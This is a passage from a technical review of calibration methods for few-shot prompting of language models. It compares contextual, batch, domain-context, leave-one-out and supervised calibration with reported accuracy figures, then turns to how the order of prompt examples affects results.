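Other summary figures in the paper are also slightly off. Zhao and colleagues report that the calibrated 2.7B model beat the uncalibrated 175B model by up to 19.3 points, the difference on AGNews with no examples. The difference on CB was 19.6 points, although the smaller model was ahead there even without calibration. They also write that calibration removed three of the four drops in accuracy between prompts with no examples and prompts with one. They are referring to the classification datasets, where their table shows that it removed only the 2.7B model's drop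 on DBPedia. The drops on AGNews and TREC shrank to 3.6 and 2.0 points, and the one on CB grew from 10.8 to 17.0.

### Stability across examples and formats

The most striking result in the table is for the 175B model on AGNews with four examples, where mean accuracy rose by 24.9 points. The standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3, so the choice of examples hardly mattered any more. For the 13B model on film directors with one example, the standard deviation fell from 21.4 to 4.0.

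These cases are not typical. Of the 66 comparisons with at least one example in the prompt, the standard deviation fell in 39, rose in 25 and stayed the same in two. Zhao and colleagues describe the increases as small. The largest were 4.0 points, compared with decreases of up to 17.4. Each standard deviation is a rough estimate from only five sets of examples, so many of the smaller changes in either direction could be due to chance. The results suggest that calibration often removes a large spread but does not reliably reduce a small one. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports a similar benefit for GPT-2 on AGNews, where contextual calibration reduced the standard deviation of the F1 score across ten sets of examples from 0.25 to 0.10.

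Calibration also helped when Zhao and colleagues kept the examples fixed and changed the format. Average and worst-case accuracy rose across the 15 film-review formats, and the variance fell. They also tested 15 paraphrases for each of three LAMA relations (place of birth, place of death and location of headquarters). Average and worst-case accuracy rose again, but the researchers claim lower variance only for the film reviews. They conclude that calibration reduces but does not remove the need to search for a good prompt.

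Calibrate Before Use is best known for the effect of example order, but it doesn't directly test whether calibration removes that effect. Zhao and colleagues ran the 240-prompt ordering experiment without calibration, and their calibrated comparisons changed the example sets or the format. If labels late in the prompt mainly shift the decision threshold, calibration should help with order too, and the AUROC results make this plausible. Some of the measured benefit may also come from correcting for example sets with unequal numbers of each label, which a user could avoid by balancing the sets.

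### GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues also tested calibration on GPT-2 with the same tasks and procedure, which provides a partly independent check. Calibration raised mean accuracy in 35 of 40 comparisons, excluding LAMA, where the GPT-2 figures duplicate those of the 2.7B GPT-3. Mean accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.0% on SST-2 with no examples, and from 33.6% to 69.5% on DBPedia with one example.

GPT-2 also had the largest loss in the paper. On CB with no examples, calibration lowered its accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. With no examples there is only one prompt, so a single bad estimate of p_cf affects the whole result. The other losses were all on CB, RTE and DBPedia with zero or one example, and none exceeded 6.0 points. With four or eight examples, calibration helped GPT-2 on every task.

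### The choice of content-free input

To see how much the choice of content-free input matters, Zhao and colleagues tried nine inputs on SST-2 with one example and on AGNews with none. They don't name the model, and its uncalibrated scores (66.5% on SST-2 and 48.5% on AGNews) match none of those in the main results. The table shows the gain over these scores in percentage points, sorted by gain on SST-2 from largest to smallest.

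| Content-free input | Gain on SST-2 | Gain on AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| String of random letters | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Average of "N/A", "MASK" and the empty string | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| String of random letters and digits | 11.9 | 17.0 |
| "abc" | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| "MASK" in square brackets | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| "N/A" | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Empty string | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| "the" | 2.6 | 10.5 |

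Every option improved on the uncalibrated prompt, but the gains ranged from 2.6 to 12.9 points on SST-2 and from 8.8 to 18.0 on AGNews. A single content-free input is therefore a noisy measure of bias. On SST-2, averaging three inputs scored about 4.5 points higher than the best of the three alone, presumably because their errors partly cancelled out.

Zhao and colleagues chose this average because it did best on AGNews, then used it for every other dataset. They present the method as needing no additional data, which is true for a user who adopts their three inputs, but they used AGNews labels to make the choice, and this helped their AGNews results. The advantage was probably small, since the average beat the second-best option by only one point, while the gains on AGNews in the main experiment ranged from 5.2 to 30.0 points.

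Zhao and colleagues compared contextual calibration with an ideal correction only on AGNews, using the 175B model. They used the labelled validation set to find the best possible diagonal W, which they call an oracle, and contextual calibration came surprisingly close to its accuracy. Labels would therefore have added little to the estimate of W on that dataset. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the oracle on RTE or TREC, where the calibrated model still made many mistakes. Doing so could have shown whether p_cf was wrong or whether no diagonal W would have helped. The oracle also had the same form as contextual calibration, so it couldn't show what a more flexible correction might achieve.

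### Errors that depend on the input

The method requires the probability of every candidate answer, so it does not work with a system that returns only text. A more basic limit is that it makes the same correction for every test input. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, split the error in a model's log odds, the quantity called separation above, into two parts:

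```
true log odds = model's log odds
              + a correction that depends on the input
              + a correction that is the same for every input
```

Contextual calibration estimates only the last term. Suppose a model mistakes sarcasm for praise and gives a sarcastic, unfavourable review a Positive score of 0.8, but gives a dry, favourable one 0.6. Any threshold that labels the first review correctly mislabels the second. For the same reason, the method cannot help when a model has learned the task backwards and generally scores unfavourable reviews higher.

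Gundem and colleagues therefore multiply the log odds by a learned factor before adding a constant. A negative factor reverses the model's preference between two labels. To fit the factor, they leave some of the prompt's examples out and have the model classify them. They tested this on SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five grades, using the chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct and eight examples. Accuracy was 24% without calibration, 25% with methods that only add a constant (including contextual calibration), and 44% with the learned factor. For the neighbouring grades "negative" and "very negative", the factor was −0.19, so a stronger preference for one was weak evidence that the other was correct.

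Gundem and colleagues also re-tested contextual calibration, with the same three content-free inputs, on three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the macro-F1 score (F1 averaged across labels), averaged over seven datasets for prompts with four examples and over nine datasets for prompts with eight or sixteen.

| Model | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 53.5 → 60.3 | 47.0 → 53.9 | 49.8 → 54.6 |
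| Llama-2-7B-chat | 67.6 → 62.3 | 60.8 → 53.4 | 60.7 → 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 72.2 → 61.3 | 61.9 → 53.7 | 61.5 → 53.8 |

Contextual calibration helped Qwen but made the other two models worse at every number of examples. These researchers were promoting a rival method, but that probably doesn't explain a drop of about 5 to 11 points compared with no calibration. The consistent gains found in 2021 did not carry over to these newer models. The losses were concentrated in a few datasets. For instance, with four examples, Llama's score on recognising emotions in tweets fell from 67.3 to 35.5, while its SST-2 score hardly changed.

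On a dataset of hateful and harmless tweets, all three calibrated models scored exactly as well as a classifier that gives every tweet the same label. Calibration switched Qwen from giving almost every tweet one label to giving every tweet the other, because p_cf overstated the bias so much that the correction created a new one in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues observed a related failure on a task that pairs a question with a possible answer, where the model treated "N/A" in both places as a match.

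## Does a content-free input measure the bias correctly?

Contextual calibration works only if the model treats "N/A" as no information. If the model associates "N/A" with one of the labels, or if real inputs push it towards a label in a way that "N/A" doesn't, p_cf is a poor estimate of the bias and dividing by it can make predictions worse. Since 2021, researchers have tried to estimate the bias from short phrases, random words, real test inputs and the prompt's own examples. Some have also changed the form of the correction, because a better estimate doesn't help when the error isn't a constant shift.

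### An answer's usual probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a closely related correction in *Surface Form Competition*. They focused mainly on multiple-choice questions, whose options change from one question to the next. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". They call this surface form competition because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed total of probability, so a correct but rare phrase can lose to a wrong but common one.

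Their remedy, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), scores an answer y by how much the question raises its probability:

```
score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | domain phrase)
```

The domain phrase is usually just the end of the prompt, such as "because" in "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" after the full prompt. But compared with "because" alone, the full prompt raises the probability of "it was 3 AM" by a larger factor, so "it was 3 AM", the better explanation, gets the higher corrected score. The denominator measures how common an answer is in this kind of text, so the method directly corrects common token bias. It requires scoring each option a second time, with a very short prompt.

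With the 175B GPT-3 and no examples, PMI had the best or equal-best accuracy on 10 of 16 tests. It raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of ARC, another science test. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers in that half of ARC, and PMI penalises stock phrases.

PMI also beat contextual calibration in nine of ten comparisons on the 2.7B and 175B models. However, the figures for contextual calibration came from Zhao and colleagues' paper, and the prompts evidently differed. Without correction, the 2.7B model scored 69.0% on AGNews in the PMI experiments, but 44.7% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. PMI lowered the score from 69.0% to 67.9%, yet this counted as a win because contextual calibration had raised the score from 44.7% to 63.2%.

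*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanation behind PMI by adding up the probability that a model gives to all the listed options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" gets 0.55 and "puddle" gets 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would reach only 0.45, so competition between wordings could not have changed the answer. The same holds whenever the leftover probability is smaller than the leading option's margin over the next one.

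Listing the options in the prompt with letters and adding one solved example is a simple way to shrink the leftover. All six models then put nearly all their probability on the options, but accuracy did not always rise. Curie (one of the GPT-3 models) and OPT 30B did best with the prompt format that put the least probability on the options, while FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, two instruction-tuned models, needed to see the options to do well. A model can evidently learn which answers are allowed without getting much better at choosing among them. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, listing the options raised their total probability by about 67 percentage points on average and accuracy by only 6. Adding the question raised the total by 3 points and accuracy by 12.

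PMI always helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI for base models when the prompt doesn't list the options. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend listing the options with letters and not adjusting the probabilities.

### Random words from the task's own texts

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, argue that "N/A" misses one source of bias entirely. They distinguish three:

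- Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word regardless of context, and includes common token bias.
- Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including its format and the choice and order of its examples.
- Domain-label bias comes from the kind of text that the task uses.

They illustrate domain-label bias with a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Most medical notes are about sick patients, so ordinary medical vocabulary may push the model towards "sick" regardless of the note's content. "N/A" contains no medical vocabulary, so using it as the input can't reveal this bias.

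The researchers demonstrated the effect with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". When the test input was a string of random English words, the model had no preference between the labels. When the words were drawn at random from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, although the two classes were nearly equal in size. The researchers measured domain-label bias by adding up the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each label and halving the sum. If "no preference" means 50% for each label, the result for the tweets is 0.45.

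Their correction, domain-context calibration, uses such strings in place of "N/A":

```
score(y) = P(y | input, prompt) / average of P(y | random text, prompt)
```

The method averages over 20 random texts, so it needs 20 extra runs per prompt. Each text has as many words as an average input, drawn at random from unlabelled texts of the task, and about 50 unlabelled texts are enough. Drawing the words at random removes most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary.

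Fei and colleagues report average macro-F1 gains of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 across 24 datasets, with most of the improvement on datasets that have a large domain-label bias. The table shows average macro-F1 on three of these datasets, which test detection of hate, irony and offensive language in tweets.

| Model and number of examples | Uncalibrated | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
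|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J, 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Contextual calibration hurt performance badly when the prompt had no examples, and adding examples did not remove the bias. But these tasks are among the least favourable for the method. Domain-label bias was small on film reviews and smallest on tasks such as RTE, where the model compares two statements.

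Comparing corrections can also show where a bias comes from. If random English words remove it, it probably comes from the prompt or the label words, but if only words from the task's own texts remove it, it comes from those texts. On the hate-speech task, GPT-J still predicted mostly "hate" however many random English words the researchers used, while using more words from the tweets gradually balanced its predictions. On three sentiment datasets, the bias came from "N/A" itself. Calibrating with it made GPT-J favour Positive, and a longer string of "N/A" made this worse, whereas the same number of random English words did not.

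Choosing label words unrelated to the task can also avoid the bias. When X and Y replaced "neutral" and "hate", random words from the tweets worked no better than random English words, so the domain-label bias was gone. But the meaningful labels gave the best results after domain-context calibration, presumably because they let the model use what it has already learned about hate speech.

Random words also carry content. If 80% of a website's messages were hateful, random words from those messages should make "hate" more likely, and the correction would cancel some of that legitimate evidence. Like contextual calibration, this correction assumes that a neutral input should make all labels equally likely.

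### The average prediction over a batch

Zhou and colleagues gave up artificial inputs altogether. Batch calibration runs the model on a batch of M real, unlabelled inputs and takes its average prediction as the bias:

```
bias(y)  = [P(y | x1, prompt) + ... + P(y | xM, prompt)] / M
score(y) = P(y | x, prompt) / bias(y)
```

In their experiments, they averaged the log probabilities over the batch and subtracted that average from each input's log probabilities. With two labels, this means subtracting the batch's average separation from each input's separation. The two versions can differ slightly, but they give the same labels in the following example.

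With the two-shot prompt from earlier, the input "N/A" gives Positive a probability of 0.618. The table shows invented scores for five reviews under the same prompt. Batch 1 contains reviews B, C, D and E, of which two are favourable and two unfavourable. In batch 2, A replaces D, so three of the four reviews are favourable.

| Review | True label | Model's probability of Positive | Contextual calibration (threshold 0.618) | Batch 1 (threshold 0.75) | Batch 2 (threshold 0.8125) |
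|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 0.95 | Positive | not in batch | Positive |
| B | Positive | 0.90 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| C | Positive | 0.80 | Positive | Positive | Negative (wrong) |
| D | Negative | 0.70 | Positive (wrong) | Negative | not in batch |
| E | Negative | 0.60 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Without calibration, the model would label all five reviews Positive. Contextual calibration corrects E but not D, because this prompt pushes real reviews towards Positive more strongly than it pushes "N/A". Using the average score of batch 1, 0.75, as the threshold separates the two classes perfectly. In batch 2 the average rises to 0.8125 because there are more favourable reviews, and C becomes Negative even though neither C nor the prompt has changed. This method can't distinguish a biased model from a batch with unequal classes, so even if every review in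 a batch were favourable, at least one would fall below the average and be labelled Negative, unless all the scores were equal.

Zhou and colleagues tested the small (S) and large (L) versions of Google's PaLM 2 with one example per label. The table shows average accuracy over 13 tasks, most of which require comparing two texts.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | Batch calibration |
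|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

The difference was largest on tasks where artificial inputs are misleading. In QNLI, for example, the question-and-answer task from the previous section, a pair of "N/A"s looks like a match. Contextual calibration lowered the small model's accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%, and domain-context calibration to 65.6%. Batch calibration raised it slightly, to 82.5%.

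Batch calibration needs no extra runs, since it uses predictions the program makes anyway. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results. A program that receives inputs one at a time can keep a running average, but its first corrections will be unreliable. The main experiments avoided this problem by averaging over the whole test set before correcting any predictions.

The researchers also tested whether calibration removes the effect of example order, which the 2021 experiments had left open. They shuffled four examples for RTE and found that the order barely affected accuracy after batch calibration. The test covers only one task and uses a different correction from the 2021 experiments, but it supports the idea that order mainly shifts the decision threshold.

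Some results fit the weakness in the worked example. With no examples in the prompt, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on CB from 85.7% to 67.9% and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 86.5% to 84.0%. Both datasets are unbalanced. In the experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, giving the same answer to every BoolQ question scored 62.2% or 37.8%, depending on the answer, and one of CB's three labels was correct only 8.9% of the time. Imbalance alone can't explain the results, because with one example per label, batch calibration raised the same model's accuracy on CB from 45.7% to 78.2%. When the model's own bias is large enough, removing it raises accuracy more than the unequal classes lower it. CB also has only 56 test items, so one item changes accuracy by almost two points.

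People who have labelled data can adjust the strength of the correction, from no correction to more than the full correction. Zhou and colleagues chose the strength using 128 labelled examples per class, which raised average accuracy on PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%. The largest gain was on CB, from 75.0% to 83.9%.

### Measuring bias separately from accuracy

All these comparisons are based on accuracy or F1. A correction could raise accuracy and still leave a strong preference for one label, or remove the preference without raising accuracy. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) therefore measures label bias directly, in two ways.

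The first, BiasScore, looks at the model's probabilities. For each true label, they average the predictions over inputs with that label, then average these averages, so that a common class doesn't count for more than a rare one. BiasScore is the distance between the result and equal probabilities:

```
BiasScore = 1/2 × sum over labels of |average P(y) − 1/number of labels|
```

The second, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD), looks at the model's answers. It is the typical gap between the accuracy on one class and overall accuracy, divided by overall accuracy:

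```
RSD = sqrt(average over classes of (class accuracy − overall accuracy)²) / overall accuracy
```

For example, suppose a test set has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. A model that classifies 90% of the favourable reviews and 30% of the unfavourable ones correctly has an overall accuracy of 60% and an RSD of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If it classified 60% of each correctly, its accuracy would be the same but its RSD would be zero.

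BiasScore and RSD can give different results. A model that gives Positive a probability of 55% for every review has a BiasScore of only 0.05. But it always answers Positive, so its accuracy is 100% on positive reviews and 0% on negative ones, and its RSD is 1.

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to ten models on 279 tasks. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, with 7 to 40 billion parameters. With at most two examples, the Llama 2 models had an RSD of 0.6 or more, and the base versions were near 0.9. With eight examples, RSD fell to about 0.4, and adding more made little difference. Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, which suggests that the tuned models were right on more classes but also more confident in the answers they were biased towards.

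Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all on average, and it made both kinds of bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few examples, but with eight or more examples it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models. The researchers suspect that strings like "N/A" or shuffled words are unlike anything in these models' instruction-tuning data, so the models' outputs on them are a poor guide to their outputs on real inputs.

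They also tried LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, using 16 labelled examples per task. It improved performance far more than contextual or domain-context calibration. It also lowered RSD, meaning accuracy became more even across classes, though RSD was still fairly high. But BiasScore went up, meaning the model's average probabilities moved further from equal.

They also qualify the 2021 account of majority label bias. On 197 two-label tasks with eight examples in the prompt, an unequal split of labels had little effect on bias or performance until more than 75% of the examples shared a label. Random selection often produces a 5–3 split, which does little harm on average in these newer models.

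### Corrections learned from the prompt's own examples

The examples in a prompt are real inputs with known labels, which makes them a natural source for estimating bias. But if the full prompt is used to classify them, the model could copy their labels. To avoid this, Reif and Schwartz use leave-one-out calibration. They remove each example in turn and have the model classify it using the others. They then average the predictions within each label, average those results across labels, and divide by the final average as in contextual calibration.

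Averaging the scores within each label first, then taking the midpoint of those averages, removes the problem with unequal classes. If the four reviews of batch 2 were examples with known labels, the favourable ones would average 0.883 and the single unfavourable one would score 0.60. A threshold at the midpoint, 0.742, classifies all four correctly, whereas the plain average of 0.8125 misclassifies C. Batch calibration can't do this because it uses unlabelled inputs.

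With 8 or 16 examples, leave-one-out calibration clearly beat contextual and domain-context calibration on performance and both measures of bias. It nearly matched LoRA's performance with less bias, but needs one extra run per example. The estimate is unreliable with very few examples, and some tasks had large differences in accuracy between classes even with 16.

Leave-one-out calibration, PMI with a fixed set of labels, domain-context calibration and batch calibration each add the same constant to every input's log odds, so none of them can reverse the model's ranking of inputs when that ranking is wrong. In a two-label example from Gundem and colleagues, a model is right 30% of the time. Moving the threshold raises its accuracy to at most 50%, but moving the threshold and reversing the scores raises it to 80%.

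Their method, supervised calibration, is the one from the previous section that multiplies the log odds by a learned factor. It fits this factor, the slope w, and an intercept b for each label c, relative to a reference label:

```
corrected log odds of c = w × model's log odds of c + b
```

With a slope of 1, the correction is only a constant shift. Given four examples, for instance, the program can get training data by putting two of them in a shorter prompt, in either order, and having the model classify the other two. It repeats this with other pairs and fits the slopes and intercepts by logistic regression.

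Five labels require four slopes and four intercepts, so fitting them to eight examples could easily lead to overfitting. To limit this, Gundem and colleagues penalize corrections that give different answers for the same input when the examples in the shorter prompt change. They also keep the slopes and intercepts close to values that leave the model's output unchanged. They then average predictions from several of the shorter prompts to get the final answer.

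Across three chat models of about 7 billion parameters, the method raised macro-F1 by an average of 11.1 points over no calibration and 7.1 over batch calibration. A version with every slope fixed at 1 also beat the earlier methods, so only part of the gain came from the slopes, and the rest came from a better estimate of the constant shift. The method's results varied more than those of the simpler methods.

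The extra accuracy takes more computing time. With four examples, the method took 23 seconds to classify 256 inputs when it used one shorter prompt of each size and 135 seconds when it used six, while the simpler corrections took about 10.5 seconds. With eight examples, it took 43 and 260 seconds, while the simpler corrections took about 11.

### Examples that change with each query

Many systems search a large collection for the examples most similar to each new input, so contextual calibration has to repeat its three extra runs for every query. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids these runs by using predictions that the model already makes as it reads the examples.

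A left-to-right model computes a prediction just before each example's label, using only that example's input and the examples before it. If it expects Negative and the label turns out to be Positive, the label is surprising. The researchers define surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

```
surprise = −log P(actual label | example's input, earlier examples)
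```

A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. On four datasets, adding a positive example to a fixed prompt shifted the model further towards Positive when the example's label was more surprising, and more surprising negative examples shifted it further towards Negative. Surprise calibration records the probabilities of all the labels at each example and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which processes the examples in order and outputs an adjustment to each label's log probability. The network has to be trained on labelled data, but after that it needs no extra runs of the language model.

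The tests used two Qwen2.5 models and eight datasets. For each query, a search system chose three examples by word overlap. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Contextual calibration for each query | Batch calibration with one fixed correction | Surprise calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 81.0 |

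Contextual calibration lowered accuracy in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, even though p_cf was re-estimated for every prompt. The cause was evidently the content-free inputs, not an outdated p_cf. Surprise calibration lowered accuracy in none of the 16, but the comparison somewhat favours surprise calibration because contextual calibration uses no labelled data.

Tan and colleagues also report an "anti-recency bias", a tendency for predictions to shift away from the labels the model has just seen. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in the 2.7B GPT-3. A correction that assumed a preference for the last label would have made these models' predictions worse, which is a good reason to estimate the bias for each model.

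### Labels of several tokens

Zhao and colleagues used labels that a model can identify from the first token. But "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token, as do bank query labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tests contextual calibration on the probability of the whole label instead.

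In an invented example, a one-token label has a probability of 0.1 for "N/A" and 0.6 for the real input, while a three-token label has probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 6 for the short label and 100 for the long one, so calibration chooses the long label despite its tiny probability. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so changes across several tokens multiply and make the quotients of long labels much more extreme.

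Normalised contextual calibration first takes the nth root of a label's probability, where n is its number of tokens, and then divides:

```
score(y) = P(y | input, prompt)^(1/n) / P(y | content-free input, prompt)^(1/n)
```

The long label's score is now the cube root of 100, or about 4.6, so the short label scores higher, at 6. Taking the root doesn't correct for labels with very predictable endings. For example, after "Business &", the model is almost certain to write "Finance", which raises the label's average whatever the input. Dividing by the content-free score removes that advantage.

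The researchers tested four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets with five examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, average macro-F1 was 54.2 without correction, 54.7 with the root alone, 15.4 with contextual calibration of whole labels and 63.5 with the normalised version. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of bank query, contextual calibration scored 0.1 and the normalised version 59.5. The 0.1 isn't evidence against the 2021 procedure as published, which used only the first token, but it shows that the obvious extension to whole labels can fail badly.

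Normalised calibration lowered Llama's score on AGNews from 83.8 to 78.0 and on SST-5 from 42.3 to 38.2. These datasets have only four and five labels, so five examples can cover them all, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the correction was unnecessary there. The method solves the problem of length, but it still relies on five content-free inputs (including "Lorem ipsum") and so keeps their other problems. The five extra runs per prompt also have to cover every label, which takes a lot of computation when there are dozens.

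### When contextual calibration is still good enough

The best-supported criticism is that "N/A" has content. It skewed GPT-J's predictions on sentiment and PaLM 2's on pairs of texts, and calibration's benefit varied with the choice of content-free input in the 2021 experiments. The case against using the method on instruction-tuned models is also strong. Reif and Schwartz found that it increased their bias across many tasks, and Gundem and colleagues found large losses on two of three chat models. Fei and colleagues found that it lowered text-davinci-002's average on the three tweet tasks from 64.1 to 56.7 when the prompt included instructions.

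Two other criticisms of contextual calibration are valid but also apply to most of the alternatives. The first is that it assumes labels are equally common. Domain-context and batch calibration assume this too, and batch calibration is affected more because its threshold moves with the inputs it receives. If the classes are unequal in known proportions, contextual calibration has an advantage because its threshold doesn't depend on the batch and the user can multiply the scores by the known frequencies. The second criticism is that it can't reverse a wrong preference, which also applies to every method here that only adds a constant to the log odds.

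The 2021 method remains reasonable for a base model with a fixed prompt, short single texts, one-token labels and roughly equal classes, especially when no other inputs are available. The clearest case is film reviews. On SST-2, the method raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 93.2% to 95.8% and cut the standard deviation across examples from 5.2 to 0.6 points, matching batch calibration. With a few dozen unlabelled inputs from a balanced task, batch calibration is usually better and takes less compute. For instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples in the prompt, leave-one-out calibration is better, and it doesn't require balanced test inputs.

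## Do the order and place of the examples still matter in later models?

Calibration corrects the model's answers without changing the prompt. Another approach is to look for an order of the examples that works well. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They found good orders for every model they tested, but a good order for one model was often a bad one for another.

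### Good orders differ between models

Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four example film reviews from SST-2, two with each label, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Larger models varied less on film reviews, but their accuracy still varied with order on Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. Adding examples raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

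One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The researchers ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and computed the correlation between the rankings (1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation). Between the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3, it was 0.05. They also looked at the sequence of labels alone, such as P P N N or N P P N, and found no sequence that worked well across models.

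This doesn't rule out a shared pull towards the last label, because the same pull could favour different orders in different models. Ending on a negative example would help a model that otherwise leans towards Positive, by bringing its answers closer to balance, but would make a model that already leans towards Negative worse.

*OptiSeq* (2025) tested all six orders of three example AGNews articles on three newer models and found that the best order depended on both the model and the article being classified. Across its datasets, average accuracy varied between orders by about 17 percentage points on classification and about 12 on generating sequences of software calls.

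Lu and colleagues found that most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, which fits a shifted threshold. They also applied contextual calibration to different orders of the same examples, a test missing from the 2021 calibration paper. With two examples and the largest GPT-2, calibration greatly raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. Either the content-free inputs measured the shift badly, or order also affects how well the model tells the classes apart. The later result with batch calibration, where order barely mattered on RTE, favours the first explanation, but each test was very limited in scope.

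### Choosing an order without labelled data

With enough labelled data, one could try every order and keep the best. Someone with only four labelled examples can't, so Lu and colleagues have the model write its own test inputs:

1. Build a prompt from each of the 24 orders of the examples.
2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes a new review and a label in the same format.
3. Collect the new reviews in a probing set and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
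4. Have the model classify the whole probing set with each of the 24 prompts.
5. Score each order by the entropy of the predictions and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the labels. The researchers tried two versions:

```
GlobalE = − sum over labels of share(y) × log share(y)
LocalE  = average over inputs of [ − sum over labels of P(y) × log P(y) ]
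```

Here share(y) is the fraction of the probing set to which the model gives label y, and P(y) is its probability for y on a single input. Suppose the model calls half of the reviews Positive with one order and 90% with another. The GlobalE scores are 0.69 and 0.33, so GlobalE ranks the first order higher. LocalE instead penalises overconfidence. A prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06, while one of 70% to 30% has 0.61.

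Neither score measures accuracy. A model that labelled the probing set at random would get nearly the highest possible GlobalE. The method works to the extent that bad orders lower accuracy by making the model favour some labels over others. Like contextual calibration, GlobalE assumes that the classes are about equally common.

Lu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 13% with GlobalE and 9.6% with LocalE across eleven classification datasets. Most of the benefit went to the smaller models. GlobalE raised average accuracy from 57.5% to 67.0% for the 0.8B GPT-2, but only from 80.6% to 81.7% for the 175B GPT-3. The larger model also had less to gain from a better order. Its four best orders, picked by actual accuracy, averaged 84.2%, and on SST-2 they beat the average order by less than a point. Because of the cost, the researchers ran the 175B model on only two sets of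 examples, with 12 orders of each.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* describes its method for choosing an order as a safe option that brings a marginal improvement at worst, but its results include a few losses. For instance, GlobalE lowered the smallest GPT-2's accuracy on TREC from 49.2% to 46.1%. It still did better than putting two of the four labelled examples in the prompt and using the other two to choose an order. On SST-2, that approach gave the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 an accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 84.8% for GlobalE.

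Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, also use the model's predicted label probabilities to order the examples, with variants that depend on how much is known about the task. They report higher accuracy and better statistical calibration on thirteen datasets, using nine models with 0.7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Reordering examples or replacing them

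Much research on few-shot prompts is about which examples to include. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues tested whether that choice has a larger effect than order, using the grid described in the first section (ten sets of examples, each in ten orders). They tested 15 models, including Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama 3 models of various sizes and two distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The abstract mentions GPT-5, but they tested GPT-5 Nano, a small version. The prompts had two examples per class for classification and eight for mathematics problems.

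The researchers measured both effects by the standard deviation of accuracy. It averaged 1.97 percentage points when they reordered the same set of examples and 2.25 when they changed the set but kept the same shuffle, so the choice of examples mattered only about 14% more than their order. On the mathematics problems, the choice mattered 46% more.

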